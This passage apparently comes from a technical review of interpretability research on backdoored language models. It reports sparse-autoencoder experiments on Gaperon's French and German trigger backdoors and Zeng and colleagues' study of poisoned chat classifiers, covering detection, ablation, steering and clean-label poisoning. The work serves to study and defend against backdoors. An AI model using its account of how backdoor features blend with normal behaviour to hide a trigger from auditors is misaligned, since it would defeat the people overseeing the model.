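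They first looked for features that detect the trigger. A good detector is active at the last token of triggered prompts and inactive on two kinds of control, ordinary requests for a translation and random pretraining text. They scored each feature with

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

One attention feature was active on 99.4% of triggered prompts (its recall), but only 21.3% of its activations occurred on triggered prompts (its precision). Its F1 was 0.35.

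They then tested in two ways whether the features controlled the language switch. In the ablation test, they replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, zeroed up to ten of the best detectors, and counted how many triggered prompts still switched language. In the steering test, they added a feature's direction to the activations on clean prompts and counted how many switched. Each test used 100 prompts. The table shows results for one SAE at each place in layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, trained with the larger share of triggered examples.

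| Trigger and place | F1 of the best detector | Clean prompts that switch after steering (%) | Triggered prompts that switch, all features kept (%) | Triggered prompts that switch, detectors set to zero (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, attention | 1.000 | 1 | 97 | 100 |
| French, MLP | 1.000 | 1 | 100 | 98 |
| French, residual stream | 0.999 | 89 | 82 | 3 |
| German, attention | 1.000 | 0 | 93 | 96 |
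| German, MLP | 1.000 | 0 | 95 | 93 |
| German, residual stream | 0.999 | 0 | 92 | 0 |

All six detectors identified the trigger almost perfectly, though only those in the residual stream had much control over the language. The attention and MLP features made no errors, but removing them made almost no difference, as with the sticker neuron in the hypothetical classifier Spread.

The residual stream should do better here because, as Kulumba and colleagues had found, it already carries the signal by layer 7. The attention and MLP outputs at layer 15 contain only what that layer adds, so removing that small addition leaves the rest of the signal in place. Antoun and colleagues tested attention and MLP features in this model only in layers 15 and 26. Features in layers 3 to 7, where heads assemble the trigger, or in the last MLP might give more control.

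The gap between detection and control also exists for ordinary features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, studied features in two Gemma models and found that those closely tied to particular input words rarely had a clear effect on the output. One feature was active on the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly only made the model repeat "school", a likely next word after "primary". Another feature had no such link to its input words, and amplifying it made the model write about hair. Discarding the features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective.

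Features can also appear too late in the network to control the output language. In the final residual stream of Gaperon-8B, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts and mostly promoted common French words. But steering with this layer's features produced French at most 3% of the time, and after they were ablated, 77% of answers were in French, compared with 71% before. Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as reflecting a language choice already made earlier in the network.

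### How much the ablation removes

After the ablation in the French residual-stream run, the model gave 89% of its answers to triggered prompts in English, its normal language. Antoun and colleagues describe an example in which the prompt is about a figure in educational innovation and the ablated model continues sensibly in English about a school.

The ablation may still be less precise than it looks. This SAE was trained with a target of one active feature per token on average. If only the trigger feature is active at the last trigger token, setting it to zero leaves just the constant b, which is the same for every text. The ablation would then erase everything the residual stream holds at that position, much as Kulumba and colleagues did when they corrupted the stream there. The model could still write sensible English because later layers can read the earlier tokens again. A more specific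 test would zero the same feature but keep the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

The results also varied between SAEs. With an SAE of 131,072 features instead of 32,768, the French residual-stream ablation reduced the switch from 89% to 28%, and steering worked on only 4% of clean prompts. Two other residual-stream SAEs allowed five active features per token and had perfect French detectors, but inserting their reconstructions stopped the switch to French even with no features removed. The 82% and 3% in the table therefore show what is possible with a well-chosen SAE, and an auditor could not expect the same results from the first one they train.

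### Why German is harder to switch on

Removing features stopped the German trigger completely, but adding them to clean prompts almost never produced German. In the runs that covered every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, steering reached 54% for French and at most 1% for German. Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because less than 1% of the training text was German. The model may have learned German well enough to write it when the full trigger is present, but not when it receives only one part of the signal.

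Their own results give some reason to doubt this. In a separate experiment, they trained SAEs on text without triggers, and adding one residual-stream feature from these SAEs switched 93% of clean prompts to German. A single direction can therefore be enough, despite the small amount of German in the training data. This feature probably represents ordinary German, while the features in the table mainly represent the trigger.

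In the residual-stream SAE in the table, the same feature was the best detector for both the French and German triggers, which also supports that reading. The feature must indicate that one of the triggers is present without specifying which. Zeroing it could stop both triggers, but adding it would not specify German as the output language. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 13 of the 27 layers where a comparison was possible had at least one good detector that worked for both triggers. The smallest model had no such detectors.

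Training SAEs without triggers was meant to imitate the situation of an auditor who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger. In layer 15, these SAEs still contained fairly good detectors, with an F1 of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, and a feature that switched 91% of clean prompts to French. But the SAEs that steered best couldn't test ablation, because their reconstructions had already reduced the share of triggered prompts that switched language to 16% for French and 0% for German. In layer 26, ablation reduced this share from 75% to 39% for French and from 92% to 39% for German.

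Even in this experiment, Antoun and colleagues used triggered prompts to choose which features to test. A real auditor would face tens of thousands of features, including many for ordinary French and German, without knowing which were related to a backdoor.

### How localized the backdoor is

The Gaperon backdoor clearly involves selective components. The evidence would be stronger with fake triggers like those in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. Antoun and colleagues used only translation requests and random text as controls, so a feature that responds to any odd Latin phrase could also have scored well. We would expect such a feature to give a detector that works for both triggers.

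The backdoor's causal effect is highly concentrated in the residual stream of layer 15, but not in the early heads, where the ten strongest account for at most a quarter of it. At layer 15, ablating the single most important feature reduced the share of French answers by 67 percentage points, compared with 79 for all the selected features together. For German, the reductions were 90 and 92 points. Many heads write the signal, and by the middle of the network it lies mostly along one direction. Karayalçin and colleagues found something similar in image transformers, where removing one direction stopped most backdoors. A defender who pruned heads or neurons could easily miss this kind of concentration.

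The evidence on separability is weakest. Pruning the heads that the German trigger shares with ordinary German does not separate the two, because it damages both. Removing residual-stream features looks more promising, because the model then mostly returns to English. But Antoun and colleagues report no test of how the model handles ordinary French or other tasks after the removal. Karayalçin and colleagues' claim of separability is stronger because they measured clean accuracy.

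A clean repair may still be possible even though the backdoor reuses language components. As with the *BadNets* attack that shifted each digit's label by one, a defender may only need to disable the part specific to the trigger. In Gaperon, this would mean blocking the signal between layer 7, where the model has assembled the trigger, and layer 31, where the signal turns into French. The experiments suggest that this could work, but nobody has shown that it leaves the rest of the model intact.

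### From French to other payloads

A language switch is a convenient payload but an unusual one, because the Gaperon models routinely write French and the backdoor only has to redirect an ability that is already active. A harmful backdoor may have to release behavior that safety training normally suppresses or, as in *Sleeper Agents*, make the model follow a harmful policy that adapts to each task. Although the Gaperon experiments cannot test this, Antoun and colleagues expect such backdoors to have similar parts, with some features that detect the trigger and others that carry its effect forward, but not necessarily in the same layers or positions.

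In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to study backdoors with other payloads. They poisoned three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using tasks that included classifying news articles and film reviews. Some attacks used poisoned examples with wrong labels, while clean-label attacks kept the correct ones. They compared each feature's average activation in a clean and a poisoned model, each with and without the trigger.

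The next table is for Gemma-2-9B and news articles. The four middle columns show one example of each type of feature. The last two columns give the number of features of each type among the 60 that contributed most to the backdoor when the trigger was a rare token.

| Type of feature | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger | Count, wrong labels | Count, correct labels |
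|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 35 | 10 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 14 | 6 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 10 | 26 |
| Changed by poisoning | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 1 | 18 |

The interaction features closely resemble the dormant neurons of 2018 because they barely activate until the poisoned model receives the trigger. A search for dormancy would miss the other types. Liu and colleagues thought a backdoor could also use neurons that clean inputs activate, either by switching them off or by making them fire more strongly, and the suppressed and mixed features match these two methods.

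The way the attacker poisons the data therefore seems to affect how much a backdoor overlaps with normal behavior. More than half of the top features were interaction features when the labels were wrong, but most were mixed or changed by poisoning when the labels were correct. This may be because a clean-label attack only strengthens an association with the right answer, so training is less likely to produce separate features for the trigger.

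Zeng and colleagues also reset the suspicious features to reference values while the model was running. This reduced the attack success rate to at most 10.8% in most attacks with wrong labels and at most 15.4% in most clean-label attacks, with little loss of performance on normal tasks. Even backdoors that share many features with clean behavior could therefore be largely separated from it. But identifying the features requires both the trigger and a clean version of the model, and users who download a suspicious model usually have neither.
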